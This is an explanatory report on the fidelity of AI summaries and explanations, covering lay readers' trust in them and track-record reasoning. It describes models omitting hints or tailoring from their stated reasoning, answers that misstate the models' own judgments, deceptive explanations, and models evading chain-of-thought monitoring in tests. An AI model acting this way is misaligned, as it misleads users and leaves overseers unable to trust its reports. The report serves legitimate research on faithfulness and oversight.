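Even when a summary copies a scientist's sentence exactly, a lay reader may take it more broadly than the scientist would. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) presented 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, to 240 people with graduate or professional degrees (mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers), and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

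On a five-point scale of how widely the generics applied, biomedical researchers rated them about half a point lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them about a third of a point lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point higher. The models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point.

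Nobody saw the studies behind the sentences, so we can't tell from these ratings which group was right. But the difference between the groups could lead to misunderstanding. A researcher may write "the drug lowers blood pressure" with a particular kind of patient in mind, and the 78-year-old may assume the sentence applies to her.

When asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was easier for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek was closer to the people, choosing "this study suggests" in 56% of its responses.

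Peters and Chin-Yee recommended that developers have their models summarise results in the past tense. The later experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would help laypeople enough, because changing a generic statement to the past tense lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point less than it lowered psychologists'. A summary that states the trial's age range will probably help the patient more than one that relies on her noticing a verb's tense.

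### What newer models do

Newer versions have replaced all the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on 2026 models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that this was an informal check on a single paper.

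*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the nearest large comparison, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five document collections. Human raters, who didn't know who had written each summary, scored the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. But they rated GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries as more coherent. A reader who judged by coherence would therefore tend to prefer the less faithful summary.

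Science news was a partial exception. When Liu and colleagues used automated methods to check claims against the source paper alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average. The human summaries did better when the checks also drew on outside knowledge, because their writers had added accurate background that was missing from the paper. These scores don't show how often the models left out a study's limits, because a summary can omit a limit such as the age range even when the source supports every sentence.

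*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compared AI and human summaries of a medical consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries. It found no significant difference, but the study included few summaries and few experts, and the experts had helped develop the consensus. The paper warns against concluding that the two kinds of summary were equally good.

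### Correct judgments missing from the answer

When a model leaves a limit out of an ordinary answer, it might have failed to notice the limit, or it might be able to identify it when asked. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested for this difference by asking models whether earlier research had already answered a question.

The main test used 40 research questions from papers accepted for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the models' searches. Each model gave an ordinary answer to a researcher who asked whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, the same model received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no and give a probability. Since the conference's reviewers had accepted the papers as new, the right answer was no.

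The reporting gap is the percentage of "no" judgments minus the percentage of ordinary answers that plainly describe the question as open. All six systems had one:

| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
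| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 points |

A model that always answered no would have scored perfectly on these 40 questions. But on another set that mixed studied and unstudied questions, the six systems' judgments were 89% to 99% accurate, with both kinds weighted equally. The problem also occurred mainly when the supplied paper didn't answer the question. When Zyskind supplied a paper that did, 88% to 100% of the ordinary answers said so plainly.

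Few of the unclear answers were flatly false. They typically acknowledged that the question was open but said earlier papers had covered most of it. One question was whether a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially", but in its separate judgment it put the probability that earlier work had studied this at only 30%. The paper it relied on had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

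The systems exaggerated what the cited papers established, much as the summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment broadened the findings. On the 40 questions, three of the systems claimed 43 times that a paper answered or nearly answered the question, and an independent check by an AI found 34 of these claims wrong. When the systems that had made those 34 claims checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the claims.

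Across 22 models given the same questions and papers, the gap was larger in the more capable ones. The rank correlation between capability and the gap was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Part of this correlation comes from how Zyskind measured the gap, since a weak model that wrongly classifies a question as studied has no correct judgment to leave out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the more capable models also gave fewer plain answers about the 40 open questions.

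Most of Zyskind's questions concerned machine learning. Two AI models labelled the answers and agreed 87% of the time, and a third settled their differences. It is still unknown whether similar gaps exist for drug trials or software security.

### Asking for the judgment separately

Zyskind largely closed the gap by building each answer from the model's own separate judgments:

1. The model judges whether anyone has studied the question, without writing an ordinary answer.
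2. It checks how much of the question each cited paper covers, using the full text where possible.
3. A fixed template puts the judgment first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and then the other papers as related work.

Rebuilding the answers this way raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. When all six systems had the same papers, the template raised the average share from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgment raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled.

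A rebuilt answer is still wrong if the model misjudged the question, which is why Opus and Fable reached just 85% and 82% in that comparison. It is also unclear how much the clearer answers would help people. Zyskind used AI models to stand in for researchers deciding whether to pursue a project. The share who advised explaining what the project added to earlier work fell from 52% to 49% with one pair of these simulated readers and from 70% to 39% with another.

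Changing the request also helped. Asking "Is this research question novel?" produced some of the largest gaps, including 98 points for Astra. For 30 other open questions, Zyskind instead asked which published studies had addressed each one and what they had found, and Astra's share of plain answers rose from 3% to 80%.

For the patient, this suggests asking what the trial report contains before asking for a conclusion. She could give the full report to a new chat and ask, "Did this trial include anyone over 75? Answer yes or no, and quote the sentence that shows it." The founder could ask whether any test involved stored card details before he asks whether his program is safe to launch. Nobody has shown that Zyskind's results apply to these questions, but asking takes a minute, and if the short answer conflicts with the long one, the reader knows to investigate.

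Giving the AI the full report rather than the abstract is probably worth the trouble. When Astra checked the full texts of cited papers instead of their abstracts, 92% of rebuilt answers plainly described the 40 questions as open, up from 62%.

### An AI's account of its own reasoning

If the founder asks the AI why it thinks the program is safe, the reply may describe how the AI reached its answer as well as what the code does. A second question of fidelity is whether that account matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers call the account *faithful* if it does. Much of the research on faithfulness concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

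A common test is to plant a hint in the question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint and its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, hints about which side of an issue a user favoured. The researchers checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

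The reasoning often contained no such decision. In every model, the omission was more common when the hint came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. It was also more common when the model had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Some answers may have favoured the user's side by coincidence. Still, if the AI can read emails in which the founder tells an investor that he must launch on Friday, those emails might affect its verdict on the program without appearing in the reasons it gives.

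Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give grounds for more optimism. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease partly because of the patient's age, an observer should expect that changing the age could change the diagnosis.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models. They had a panel of five AI models, including some of the 18, predict each model's answers with and without its explanations. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

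(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, they close one third of the 30-point gap to perfect accuracy. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

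But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

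Models may reveal more of their reasoning when they aren't instructed to hide it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that the eleven models tested tended to write out how they had used a hint even when they could have used it without mentioning it. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that models in GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitoring of their chains of thought under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

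None of this matters if the explanation leads the founder to a flaw he can reproduce. But if he relies on the AI's statement that it reviewed the payment code carefully, he is treating its account of its own work as evidence. In that case, he should ask for the tests so an engineer can rerun them.

### Tests that would settle the question

Developers publish too little for readers to compare how faithful their models' stated reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate research but doesn't systematically include such results in its safety framework reports.

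For explanations of other people's work, researchers could repeat Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison on current models, reporting results separately for medicine, software and mathematics. They should compare the models' explanations with experts' summaries and with what non-experts would otherwise use, such as patient leaflets and news reports. Coders should record whether each change would matter to a particular reader's decision, so that leaving out an age limit counts for more than changing "was" to "is". The researchers should also let the reader ask a follow-up question, since a patient can ask a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, about the age limit.

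Such a test would need about 200 summaries from each source in each field. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, the difference between a source that omits an important limit 10% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time.

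## Whether readers can tell a right explanation from a wrong one

An unfaithful summary does little harm if the reader notices something is wrong with it. Iizuka left the question of how well people filter an AI's statements to experiments. The results so far are discouraging, though not quite for the reason researchers usually give.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in much the same position as the schoolteacher. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough mathematics and science to follow a solution. Each person saw eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

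Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong on purpose. If nearly all had been right, people could have scored well by accepting everything.

They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- a one-sided explanation, by a second model that had instructions to explain why the answer was correct;
- the first model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought;
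- a summary of that trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots show;
- a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

The last column of the table gives false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
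| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results are more favorable to traces and one-sided explanations than their conclusion suggests. They conclude that both persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 4, so accuracy rose slightly, from 54% to 58%. The trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and tied with the two-sided explanation for the highest accuracy, at 60%.

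False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. They attribute the high false trust in the no-explanation group to people knowing too little to judge an answer alone. That is plausible, but it means that the explanations gave people some basis for judging the answer.

With four right and four wrong answers per person, each percentage in the first two columns comes from at most 100 judgments. People accepted wrong answers less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, by 11 points. If all the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −3 to 25 points. The real interval is probably wider, because someone who trusts one wrong answer is likely to trust the next. So the experiment can't establish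 which kind of explanation is best. It gives firmer evidence that none of them made people good judges, since the best groups were right about 60% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they didn't are the closest to non-experts, and their accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with a two-sided one and 59% with the trace. People who said they already knew the answer did worst with the two-sided explanation, at 62%, against 80% with the answer alone. Some of them may have abandoned what they knew because of the objections, though these subgroups are very small.

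One of the problems shows why arguments on both sides might not help much. The AI had evaluated an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't identify one in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the solution contains any of those mistakes.

### What a convinced reader has learned

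Suppose the founder reads a one-sided explanation of why his program is safe and finds it convincing. How much more confident he should be depends on how much more often people are convinced when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The ratio of the first rate to the second is the likelihood ratio, which in this experiment was 74/58, or about 1.28. To update his probability that the program is safe, he converts it to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back.

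If a reader starts out 50% confident that the AI is right, being convinced by its explanation should raise his confidence to 56%. If he starts at 95% because the AI is right that often on such questions, being convinced should raise it to only 96%. Almost all of his confidence should come from the AI's general reliability rather than from reading its explanation and agreeing with it. The two-sided explanation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.44, which would raise his confidence from 50% to 59%, or from 95% to 96.5%.

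The founder needs to be more than 95% confident before he launches. If he starts at 77%, a convincing one-sided explanation raises his confidence to 81%. To reach 95%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, which is far higher than any in the table.

A reader this poor at telling right answers from wrong ones can also do harm by being sceptical. Out of 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, a reader who judged like the one-sided group would reject 21 of the 50 wrong answers and 247 of the 950 right ones, or about 12 right answers for every error she caught. She would make 724 correct judgments, compared with 950 if she accepted everything.

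That can still be worth doing when errors have serious consequences. An answer she rejects has a 92% chance of being right, which is high enough for deciding what to ask a doctor but too low for the founder. Weak judgment like this matters mainly to someone who is already close to the probability they need.

These calculations assume that people would accept and reject answers at the same rates if only one in 20 were wrong. They might well become more trusting, and the errors of a more reliable AI might be harder to see.

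### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 American adults and easier material. With help from an AI that was wrong half the time, each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI's responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

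| Response | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The overall levels of agreement are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, and the differences between rows are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources were the only addition that helped with both, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.

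Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% when there were no links. Careful people probably click more, which may explain some of the difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a reader can't take for granted.

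In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people questioned ChatGPT themselves. One was working out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. This participant at first accepted ChatGPT's answer, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. Follow-up questions were less useful. When participants tried again with prompts such as "Explain step by step", they gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

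Contradictions were another useful cue. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still agreed with the AI 70% of the time even when they saw one of these, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

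None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was a strong sign of error. Finding none was much weaker evidence that the answer was right, because 9 of the 12 wrong explanations were also consistent, which gives a consistent explanation a likelihood ratio of 12/9, or 1.33. Contradictions are also harder to find in long technical explanations than in the short paragraphs used in this experiment, and the founder may not be able to tell when two statements about encryption conflict.

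### Arguments for false claims

A wrong answer can mislead people more when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their ratings. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, its verdict alone raised belief in the headline by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32.

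An earlier version, Danry and colleagues' *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia statements. The main results are the same in both versions. One of the earlier version's trivia examples has its labels reversed, with "The black box in a plane is black" listed as true, although flight recorders are orange.

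Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it seems that lies are more convincing, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little when an honest AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive AI disagrees.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict, which suggests some readers noticed the gap in the argument. For true headlines that the AI called false, bad logic made no significant difference. Checking the logic also can't expose a valid argument that starts from false facts, and those are the facts a non-expert is least able to check.

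People who did well on a short test of resisting their first impulse were not detectably better protected against deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves as knowing more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues didn't test what these people actually knew, so overconfidence is only one possible reason. The explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, and the researchers selected the better ones. The experiment therefore shows how polished false arguments can affect readers, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot produces them.

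A fluent explanation can even reassure a reader who would otherwise have been suspicious. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a program that forecast a household's weekly electricity use and a language model that explained each forecast. They corrupted some of the input data, making recent consumption look too low in the cold months and too high in the warm ones. Judges then assessed whether each forecast was reliable. They spotted 30% of the corrupted forecasts when they had no explanation and 15% when they had one.

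The explanations described the bad data accurately and made it sound sensible. In a separate test, Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges in place of people. The judges' confidence rose about as much when the explanation was swapped for one written for a different week, which suggests that they responded more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. Human readers may behave similarly, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with them.

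### Easier to read and better understood

A non-expert who can't tell whether an explanation is right might still learn more from a clear one. Researchers often measure something else, such as whether people like the text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific backgrounds compared original summaries with AI simplifications and favoured the AI version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The researchers did not test what the readers had understood, and some simplifications replaced precise terms such as "NP-hard" with vaguer ones.

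In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared 18 AI summaries with 18 human ones. Cochrane reviews pool the evidence on medical treatments, and the human summaries are often hard to read. *ReLay* (2026) cites the study as a case where AI summaries at least matched human ones on measures such as readability, informativeness and following guidelines. A summary could score well on all three and still leave the patient wrongly believing that the drug suits a 78-year-old.

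Tests with right and wrong answers are more useful. *Paper Plain* (2022) describes a reading tool that adds short plain-language "gists" to medical papers. People who used it scored 3.67 out of 7 on comprehension questions, and people who read the ordinary PDF scored 3.50. Guessing would have scored 1.75. The tool made reading easier, but its users still missed almost half the questions. One participant read only the gists of a paper and reported the highest possible confidence and the lowest possible difficulty. Another checked every gist against the original because a machine had written it.

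*From complexity to clarity* reports, more encouragingly, that AI-written summaries improved the public's understanding of science. Better understanding strengthens the last of the patient's three links, from the summary to her own belief. But it doesn't correct the summary, so if the age limit has been left out, the claim she understands will still be wrong.

### The feeling of understanding

The reader of gists who felt so confident had mistaken the feeling of understanding for understanding itself. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople both treat this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct, although a good explanation can fail to produce it and a bad one can produce it. He traces the feeling partly to two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to feel, once we know how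 something turned out, that we could have predicted it. For example, the schoolteacher may read why a theorem holds and feel that it could hardly have been otherwise.

Trout's complaint is about the feeling of understanding, not understanding itself. When the philosopher Henk de Regt read him as saying that understanding has no role in gaining knowledge, Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that this was a fundamental misinterpretation. The feeling is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate, and the reader is trying to find out whether it is.

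The experiments support his view. In Kim and colleagues' study, people rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. In the preliminary study, people who ended up agreeing with a wrong first answer from ChatGPT were as confident as those who agreed with a right one.

Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. Their percentages imply that people found the one-sided explanation helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.02, so finding the explanation helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was right. For reasoning traces, the figures were about 62% and 51%, a ratio of 1.21. But when people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of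 the time, and only 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. People also rated one-sided explanations the most helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, though a different model had written them afterwards.

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, calls the sense of clarity a "thought-terminating heuristic" because in daily life people take it as a signal that they have looked into something enough and can stop asking questions. This habit is sensible, since nobody can investigate everything, but it leaves people open to anyone who can make a claim feel clearer than it is. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, adds that in some cases the experience can compel belief, so it is more than just a consideration for the reader to weigh.

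Kim and colleagues saw something like this stopping signal. People wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when the AI gave a wrong answer with neither explanation nor sources, but only 28% of the time when the wrong answer came with an explanation. The patient is likewise less likely to ask about the age limit if the summary feels complete.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. A person's abilities are a better guide to her understanding than her own sense of it. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* discusses accounts that identify understanding with abilities such as answering questions and making predictions. The teacher could cover the AI's explanation, ask herself what would go wrong if one of the theorem's assumptions failed, and then check her answer against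 the explanation. If she can't answer, she has learned that she was following the sentences but not the argument. If she answers correctly, she understands the explanation, but the proof could still be faulty.

The cues that did help readers were sources that contradicted the AI, figures that were inconsistent with each other, and reasons that didn't support the conclusion. These had little to do with how an explanation felt. Each gave readers something to check, which fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations are useful when they make an answer easier to verify. The founder would do better to look for one claim he can test than to reread the explanation until he feels sure.

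### Experiments in which errors are rare

All of these experiments showed people far more errors than a good current model would make on similar questions. Someone who has just read 19 correct answers may barely look at the twentieth, so readers could be worse at catching rare errors than common ones. When errors are rare, readers could also be right to accept nearly every answer, so an experiment should compare their choices with simply accepting them all.

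Studies need to be large when errors are rare. Suppose the true rates of accepting wrong answers are 58% with a one-sided explanation and 47% with a two-sided one, about what Palod and colleagues observed. Researchers would need about 320 judgments of wrong answers for each kind of explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of the answers are wrong, that means 320 people each judging 20 answers, one of them wrong. Palod and colleagues had 25 people judging eight answers each.

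Studies should test readers on errors that current models make unprompted. Kim and colleagues got their wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was right, and Danry and colleagues did much the same with GPT-3. A newer model might object to such a request or include doubts that reveal the mistake. But a mistake that a newer model makes unprompted has already passed whatever checking the model does, and may be harder for a reader to catch.

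The same study needs to test comprehension, and it could copy the design of *Translating Legalese* (2023). Its 120 participants, half without a college degree, read either an expert's summary of a US Supreme Court decision or one that GPT-4 wrote for a 13-year-old's reading level, then answered questions about the case. A medical version could give people a trial summary that omits the age limit and ask whether the drug has been shown to work in a 78-year-old. The correct answer would be that the summary doesn't include enough information to tell.

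Researchers should publish the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, so that readers can calculate the likelihood ratio. If the ratio stays near 1.3 or 1.4, non-experts should base their confidence on how often the AI is right and give little weight to whether its explanation convinces them. If some way of explaining raised the ratio to 6, the founder could start out 77% confident, be convinced by the explanation, and have good reason to launch.

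## Whether a record on checked work covers unchecked work

If finding an explanation convincing is such weak evidence, most of a non-expert's confidence has to come from how often the AI has been right. But people can count right answers only where someone has found out the truth, and nobody has done that for the work in question. Relying on the track record therefore means inferring that because the AI was right where people could check, it is probably right here too.

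People make the same inference about pharmacists and smoke alarms. It is a good one if four things are true:

- The new case is of the same kind as the checked ones, and no harder.
- Nobody picked the checked cases because they were easy, impressive or convenient to mark.
- The reader is using the same system, with the same version, settings and tools.
- The system works the same way whether or not anyone will check the answer.

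### Where a record stops applying

It is often unclear which cases are of the same kind. Huang mentions that people might treat a company's success in making electric cars as evidence that it can develop electric helicopters, and says that a general account of what belongs in a track record would be complicated.

A model's record on checked work can be a poor guide to its unchecked work just because the unchecked work is harder. When the research group Epoch AI had models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra's skill carried over better to the game's sequel, which came out this year and which models know less about. It won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, though that setting is easier than the original's.

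A record can understate or overstate ability, depending on which problems are attempted and which results are reported. Huang points out that a top scientist who attempts only extremely difficult questions may have a poor record. If a company tries 500 problems and announces only the ten its model solved, readers see a record of ten out of ten.

A system can also do better on checkable questions without anyone intending it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, as schools teach students to pass the SAT. Suppose an AI gets 1% of checkable questions wrong and 15% of uncheckable ones. Its published accuracy would be 99%, but a reader with an uncheckable question should be only 85% confident in the answer.

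The founder can guard against one version of this problem by collecting all the AI's answers before he decides which to check, so the AI can't take extra care over the ones he picks. This doesn't help if the question itself makes it obvious that nobody will check the answer.

### What a run of spot checks shows

If an AI gets a proportion *e* of its answers wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* checks without an error, the reader can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

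| Random checks, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

"95% confidence" means that if the true error rate were above the limit, a run this long with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time. A single error in *n* checks raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from about 1% to 1.6% for 300 checks.

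These limits are cautious, and the reader's best guess of the error rate should usually be lower. If the founder began by treating every error rate as equally likely, after 30 clean checks he should think the next answer has about a 97% chance (31 in 32) of being right. That is more than the 95% he needs to launch, but the estimate holds only if the next question is like the 30 he checked.

His doubt about whether the record applies to his question limits how much more checks of the same kind can raise his confidence. Say he is 80% sure that it applies. If it does, the answer has a 99% chance of being right, and if it doesn't, 60%. His overall confidence should then be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 91%. Thousands more checks of the same kind could raise the 99% to nearly 100%, but that would bring his overall confidence to only about 92%. To get above 95%, he would have to be about 90%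 sure that the record applies. He would learn more from checking a few answers that resemble the one he needs.

A long explanation needs more reliable steps than a short one to be equally likely to be right. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole explanation has about an 82% chance of being right (0.99²⁰). If errors cluster in a few explanations, more explanations will be entirely right, but a reader can't assume that errors cluster. With independent errors, each step must be right about 99.7% of the time for the whole explanation to be right 95% of the time. Establishing that reliability would take about 1,170 checks of single steps with no errors found, or about as many steps as there are in 59 explanations.

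### What a non-expert can sample

Someone who can't judge the work can still check parts of the explanation.

| What the reader can check | What the check leaves untested |
|---|---|
| A quotation, against the trial report | Whether the summary leaves out a passage that changes its meaning |
| A citation, by opening the paper | Whether the paper's methods support the claim |
| A figure, against the report's table | Whether it is the right figure for the question |
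| A test, by running it again | Flaws that none of the tests look for |

If a reader checks some of an AI's quotations and finds no errors, that is evidence of a low error rate for quotations, but the conclusion may be much harder for an AI to get right. Similarly, if none of the AI's 12 tests involved the card details, the founder could rerun them all, see them pass, and still know nothing about the card details.

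Random checks are useful for estimating how many errors there are, but they are a poor way to find a particular one, such as the single bad step in a 1,000-step argument. The patient should instead check the two or three statements her decision depends on, such as the age limit. She shouldn't use those results to estimate how reliable the rest of the summary is, because she didn't choose the statements at random.

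### Forty-nine calculations out of fifty

The best recent evidence that a good record can extend to new questions comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and the answers were numbers too precise to guess. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without web search. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without web search, and the weakest of the five systems tested got 21 with it.

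The answers were not in the published literature, and Chandra and colleagues didn't filter out problems that AI could solve. The result is therefore much better evidence about new calculations than a score on old exam questions would be. But they ran each system only once, and with one error in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The experts had originally marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and Astra's answers were correct. If the markers get 4% of the questions wrong, a perfect system will appear to score 96%. Rechecking the disagreements fixes this, but it misses any question on which the expert and the AI made the same mistake. With answers this precise, that is unlikely unless both relied on the same faulty paper.

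Other tests have faulty marking too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations and put models close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

The schoolteacher can't apply Astra's 49 out of 50 directly to an explanation of a proof, because Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid. An AI might reach the right number through a derivation with a missing step. The reporting gap also shows that an AI with a record of right judgments may still explain them unfaithfully.

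A non-expert checking the work would also have missed some of the other systems' mistakes. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and two systems used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A reader who compared those formulas with the paper would probably have found that they matched.

### Work without a fixed answer

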